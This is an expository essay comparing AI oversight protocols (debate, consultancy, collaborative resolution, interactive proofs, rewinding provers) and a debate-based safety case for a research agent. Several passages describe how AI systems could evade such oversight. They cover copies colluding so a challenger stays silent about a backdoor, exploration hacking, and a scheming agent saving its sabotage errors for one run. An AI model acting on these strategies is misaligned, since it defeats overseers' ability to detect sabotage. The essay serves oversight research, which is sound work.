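An expert may defend a wrong answer because it believes the answer is right. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, collected 620 cases in which two models gave different answers to an expert-level question and exactly one was right. In the debate version, each model had to defend its first answer to the end. In the collaborative version, the models looked for the point that caused their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. A third version, double consultancy, showed the judge two independent arguments.

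The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were right on about 20% of the questions when they worked alone. Their average accuracy was 62.1% with collaboration, 57.0% with double consultancy and 49.2% with debate. Picking one of the two proposed answers at random would have scored 50%, and always trusting the stronger expert of each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than collaboration.

Collaboration between experts offers little protection against a liar. As the judge, GPT-4o-mini accepted the experts' joint answer in 605 of the 607 cases where they agreed, so a dishonest expert would only have to persuade its partner. Jiang and colleagues assumed that both experts were sincere and didn't test deliberate deception. With stronger judges, collaboration lost its advantage and debate did about three points better.

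### The results side by side

The percentages below are hard to compare across rows, because the questions differ so much in difficulty. Comparisons within a row are safer.

| Judge and study | Why somebody defends the wrong answer | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Length or effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, with human debaters (Michael and colleagues) | Assigned, hidden text | About 50% | 74% | 84% | 4.0 rounds for consultancy, 2.7 for debate |
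| People, with GPT-4 debaters (Michael and colleagues) | Assigned, hidden text | About 50% | 80% | 78% | 4.2 and 3.8 rounds |
| People (Khan and colleagues) | Assigned, hidden text | 60% | 78% | 88% | At most 900 words for either |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Assigned, hidden text | 48% | 54% | 76% | At most 900 words for either |
| Four models (Kenton and colleagues) | Assigned, hidden text in three of nine tasks | Mixed | Below debate on all tasks | Above consultancy on all tasks | Three rounds for either |
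| Five models (Elasky and colleagues) | Prover's own mistake | Not comparable | Baseline | +7 to +16 points for three, about 0 for two (macro-F1) | A second consultant gave no significant gain |
| People (Carro and colleagues) | Assigned | 41% to 51% | 49% | 58% | At most 300 words per debater |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Carro and colleagues) | Assigned | 84% to 85% | 77% | 79% | At most 300 words per debater |
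| GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B (Jiang and colleagues) | Expert's own mistake | 20% | 57% (two consultants) | 49% (62% if collaborative) | Up to five turns per expert |
| Models 400 points behind (Engels and colleagues) | Assigned | 50% by guessing | Not tested | 52% | Three rounds |

Debate helps most when an informed opponent can show the judge evidence that a liar would leave out. When the judge already has the evidence, a challenger helps if it spots mistakes better than the judge does and the judge checks its claims. Consultancy gives the least protection, because a liar can withhold contrary evidence. In the human consultancies that Michael and colleagues examined, 52% of the judges' mistakes came from failing to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

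### What would a comparison at equal cost need?

Of these studies, only that of Michael and colleagues charged the judge for time. The judge stated a probability for each answer and received the score

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability given to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who had reached 80% would gain from another round only if it was likely to raise that to about 83%. Debates scored −0.89 on average and consultancies −1.24. A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would have scored −1, so the average consultancy was worse than none at all. The charge for extra rounds explains only about 0.2 of that result at most. The rest comes largely from judges who were confident and wrong.

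Michael and colleagues describe debates as 68% of the length of consultancies. That matches the number of rounds, but each debate round contained more text. The experts' text in a debate had about 89% as many characters as in a consultancy, so the judge saved less reading than the 68% figure suggests. That figure also doesn't account for the debaters' effort.

Khan and colleagues limited debate and consultancy transcripts to the same number of words, so the two took about the same time to read. If three people judged separate consultancies and each had an independent 78% chance of being right, their majority would be right about 88% of the time, the same as one person judging a debate. On those assumptions, debate takes a third of the human work. If the same lie fooled all three judges, voting would help less and debate's advantage would be larger.

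Two studies gave consultancy a second expert, to match the extra model in a debate. In Elasky and colleagues' study, this raised macro-F1 by 2.1 points with the larger Qwen pair, which was not significant, and lowered it by 5.6 points with the smaller pair. In Jiang and colleagues' study, two separate consultants did better than two debaters. The benefit of a challenger therefore doesn't come simply from running a second model, and making two sincere experts argue can waste the extra computation.

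Cutting rounds is another way to save. When Elasky and colleagues removed all rebuttals, the judges in the successful pairs gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. A single criticism would therefore probably beat a full debate at equal cost, at least with models that haven't been trained to exploit the judge.

A full comparison would set a budget for each question, such as a dollar of computation and ten minutes of a person's time, and tune every protocol to make the best use of that budget. A judge working alone could make several attempts and take a majority vote, consultancy could use more judges, and debate could use more drafts. The budget would have to cover the drafts that debaters discard, which for Khan and colleagues were 15 out of every 16. The comparison would also have to report separately how often the judge approves wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones, because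 a protocol whose judge approves everything can use little of the budget and still look accurate if most answers happen to be right.

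## What protects the judge when no participant can be trusted?

In most of the experiments on judge accuracy, somebody argued for the true answer. Soundness in the theorems about debate also depends on an honest challenger, so it gives no protection if the prover and the challenger both want the wrong answer to pass. Chen and colleagues, who look for ways to avoid debate, say that it requires two equally capable models with the right incentives to debate, one of which must be truthful.

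Suppose a prover submits a code change that contains a back door. The challenger notices it but objects to a harmless line instead. The judge checks that line, finds nothing wrong and rules for the prover, so the change is accepted with the back door in it even though the judge made no mistake.

### Why two copies might cooperate

Two copies of one model share its knowledge and any aims it has picked up. If one of those aims is to keep the back door in the code, the challenger has as much reason as the prover not to report it.

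Two copies of a model could coordinate without exchanging messages. Each could reason that the other is the same model and will make the same choice, so if one keeps quiet, both will. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* mentions that separate runs of one system might coordinate "acausally" in this way.

A zero-sum reward discourages the two sides from colluding during training, even if one model plays both. The model's total reward is zero whether its copies fight or collude, but training adjusts each role according to that role's own reward. Suppose the challenger gets −1 for staying silent about a back door. If it points the back door out, it wins 80% of the time, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Speaking up then earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. Each time the challenger happens to speak up and wins, training makes it more likely to speak up again.

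The trained challengers in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues had the opposite fault, since they attacked correct solutions as well as wrong ones. But those experiments didn't test models that shared a hidden aim.

Training can only reinforce what the challenger tries. In exploration hacking, a model avoids certain responses that would earn high reward so that training won't reinforce them. A challenger that points out a back door once in 1,000 opportunities will do so about ten times in 10,000 debates. If it does so once in a billion opportunities, the chance that it does so at all in those 10,000 debates is about 1 in 100,000.

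The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a version of the safety case sketch as a post. One commenter suggested that the debaters might value escaping human control more than any reward in the game, and would therefore accept losing debates. One of the researchers behind the sketch replied that a silent challenger gives up reward, so evidence that the debaters have no better strategies left to try would also be evidence against collusion. The researcher conceded that nobody yet knew how to get such evidence, and that the sketch says little about collusion between the debaters and an AI judge. A judge model much less capable than the debaters might be unable to collude with them.

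Once training ends, the developer can still record who won each debate, but the result no longer changes the model. A challenger that spoke up only because training penalised silence might then stop.

One safeguard is to replace the challenger model with an ordinary computer program. This could work in the protocol of Li and colleagues, where the challenger only does a calculation and draws a sub-claim at random. The judge would then have only one untrusted model to deal with.

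### Questioning one prover

In a single-prover interactive proof, the judge asks random questions that the prover can't predict. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the example of a conference organiser who wants to know whether a schedule has any conflicts. The organiser picks one speaker or room requirement at random and checks it against fixed records. If the schedule breaks one of 200 requirements, the check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the conflict, whatever the model says to defend the schedule.

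The organiser would need about 600 random checks to find that one conflict with 95% probability, so checking all 200 requirements would be quicker. But if every bad schedule broke at least 20 requirements, 29 random checks would be enough.

More checks also give the organiser more chances to misread an entry and reject a perfect schedule, as repeated runs do in Li and colleagues' protocol.

### A record the prover can't change

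Chen and colleagues apply this idea to computations that consult human judgment. They call a computation robust if its result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the human answers is wrong. They consider robustness a natural requirement because people make mistakes, and suggest that asking several people the same question could make many tasks robust.

Suppose a review of a long contract involves 100,000 small questions, and its verdict would survive wrong answers to 5% of them. One of their protocols would then work as follows:

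1. The prover carries out the whole review, records every question and answer, and sends the judge a hash of the record. It can't change an entry later without the hash giving it away.
2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that it has a record with this hash and that the recorded answers lead to its verdict.
3. The judge picks 40 entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the judge puts those 40 questions to a person.

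A false verdict requires more than 5,000 wrong answers, so 40 checks miss all of them at most 13% of the time. With 90 checks, that chance falls below 1%. The same number of checks would be enough for a review with 100 million questions.

This protocol assumes that the prover can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also describe a version without cryptography that works even against a prover with unlimited computing power. But in that version, the judge's computer does work that grows with the size of the computation, and the judge has to ask more questions if later questions in the review depend on earlier answers.

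In one method for oracles that follow a low-degree polynomial, the judge asks only one question, but the prover may need to ask many more. If the original computation asks 1,000 questions and the polynomial has degree 50, the prover may need up to 50,000 oracle answers to construct its proof.

Robustness can be harder to meet than the stability that Li and colleagues require. Suppose a conclusion rests on a tree of majority votes in which four of every five sub-claims supporting a true claim are true. Reversing the conclusion takes eight wrong leaves out of 125 if the tree has three levels, but only 1,024 out of almost 10 million, or about 0.01%, if it has ten. If a liar changed only those 1,024 leaves, a uniformly random check would find one about once in 9,500 attempts, while Li and colleagues' weighted draw would find one at least once in 1,024. Their lower bound for black-box judgment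 also applies to single-prover proofs.

The judge also needs a description of the computation. Chen and colleagues leave open how to handle tasks that nobody knows how to write down as a procedure.

### Rewinding the prover

In October 2026, Guan and colleagues presented a method that replaces the cryptography with control over the machine that runs the model. After the model has done the computation, the judge saves its state and asks about one entry in the model's record. The judge then restores the saved state and asks about another entry. The saved state doesn't include the first question, so the model can't adjust its second answer to fit the first. Its possible answers therefore amount to a fixed record, although the judge never receives all of it. Cross-examination in debate also relies on saved copies, but there an opponent asks the questions.

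The method again requires a robust computation, and the prover must have no storage that survives the rewinding. A model that could write to an outside file might save each question and use it after being rewound. A customer who uses a model over the internet would have to trust the provider to prevent this.

Guan and colleagues tested the method with the six-pixel digit classifier from the 2018 debate experiment as the oracle. Each computation showed the classifier many random views of one image and reported whether most of its guesses matched a given digit. The judge needed a median of 74 to 80 questions, whether the computation used 256 views or 67 million. The chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. At the largest size, the judge took about an eighth as long as running the computation directly, but the prover took about 60 times as long.

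Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the test was easy. They chose images for which the vote wasn't close, and for a simple majority the judge could have sampled about 80 views without the prover's help. They also didn't count the time needed to save and restore the prover, which could matter for a large model. On the other hand, each oracle answer in the test was a quick table lookup. If the answers came from people or a large model, the judge would save far more by asking only 80 questions.

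Avoiding cryptography can save the prover some work. In a second test, on an ordinary computation without an oracle, Guan and colleagues' prover ran about twice as fast as that of a leading cryptographic proof system. They also doubt the wisdom of relying on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, and the proof assistant Lean verified the proof. Other researchers then used the result to design a faster method for solving the problem on which elliptic-curve cryptography relies.

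### Training a judge to resist false arguments

In prover-verifier games, an older approach that Anil and colleagues analysed in 2021, training teaches the judge which arguments to believe. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports two later developments. Kirchner and colleagues found in 2024 that such training made solutions easier to check for people with little time. Hammond and Adam-Day studied in 2025 when the equilibria of these games correspond to valid proof systems.

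The judge in these games relies on its training, which requires problems with known answers. Checking a new answer may then take little work, but a trick that never came up in training could still fool the judge. Amit and colleagues introduced self-proving models, which avoid this weakness by using a fixed, hand-written procedure to question the model about each answer. Chen and colleagues point out that these models are for computations that already have interactive proofs, which excludes most tasks that depend on human judgment.

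| Method | What replaces the honest opponent | Prover's work | Judge's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashed record (Chen and colleagues) | A robust computation and secure cryptography | Polynomial in the size of the computation | About 2/ε oracle questions |
| No cryptography (Chen and colleagues) | A robust computation | Polynomial in the size of the computation | At least about 1/ε oracle questions, and computation that grows with the task |
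| Low-degree oracle (Chen and colleagues) | An oracle that follows a low-degree polynomial, and secure cryptography | Polynomial, with many extra oracle questions | One oracle question |
| Rewinding (Guan and colleagues) | A robust computation and no memory that survives rewinding | Roughly proportional to the size of the computation | About 1/ε oracle questions, after preparing once for each computation |
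| Prover-verifier games | A judge trained on problems with known answers | Training, then one argument per answer | Training, then one check per answer |

### From winning debates to honest work

A developer can't infer from a proof about one answer how the model will behave on its next task. Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving try to connect proofs about single answers to future behaviour in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research with false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, does work that would take a human one or two weeks, and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

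Their argument rests on four claims:

1. Debate training has brought the agent close to an equilibrium of the game.
2. Near that equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. The share stays small while the company uses the agent.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The first claim requires evidence that the agent isn't holding back strategies that would earn it more reward. One proposal is to keep the prover fixed and train the challenger further against it. If the prover's reward hardly falls, it probably had no obvious undefended weakness. But a challenger that deliberately withholds objections could also withhold them during this test.

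A commenter on the UK AISI post doubted that a complete solution was any easier than alignment itself. Suppose the model knows a secret password that the judge could check. A password of 20 random letters has about 2 × 10^28 possibilities, so the model would almost never reveal it by chance, and training would have nothing to reward. To guarantee that the model reveals the password, developers would have to get it to share anything it knows that people can verify. The commenter thought that developers could probably handle easier cases with less capable models.

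The second claim requires human judgments without large systematic errors and a protocol that resists obfuscated arguments. The claim covers only whether answers are correct. Holland and colleagues note that a correct verdict doesn't limit what else a debater conveys through its choice of arguments.

For the third claim, the company would keep training the agent while using it. It would hold debates about every answer and action and regularly update the model with the same reward as before, so the challenger would still lose reward by staying silent about a flaw. But the company would have to keep paying for debates, whereas Irving and colleagues hoped in 2018 that a trained model could answer without them.

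The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions sabotage requires. If the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and 1% are bad, it takes ten bad actions on average. If sabotage needs 30 and the errors are independent, the chance of that many in one run is less than one in a million. But a scheming agent could save its errors for one run. If 99 runs are perfect and all 1,000 actions in another are bad, the average is still 1%. Frequent retraining could cut such a run short, provided the debates expose the bad actions.

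Separate runs must also be unable to work together, or a few bad actions in each could add up. Resetting the data centre removes any messages left for the next run, but it can't stop copies of one model from independently choosing the same plan.

Buhl and colleagues don't think the argument is strong with current techniques, and they limit it to settings where a few errors do little damage. If one bad action could cause a catastrophe, retraining the agent afterwards would be too late.
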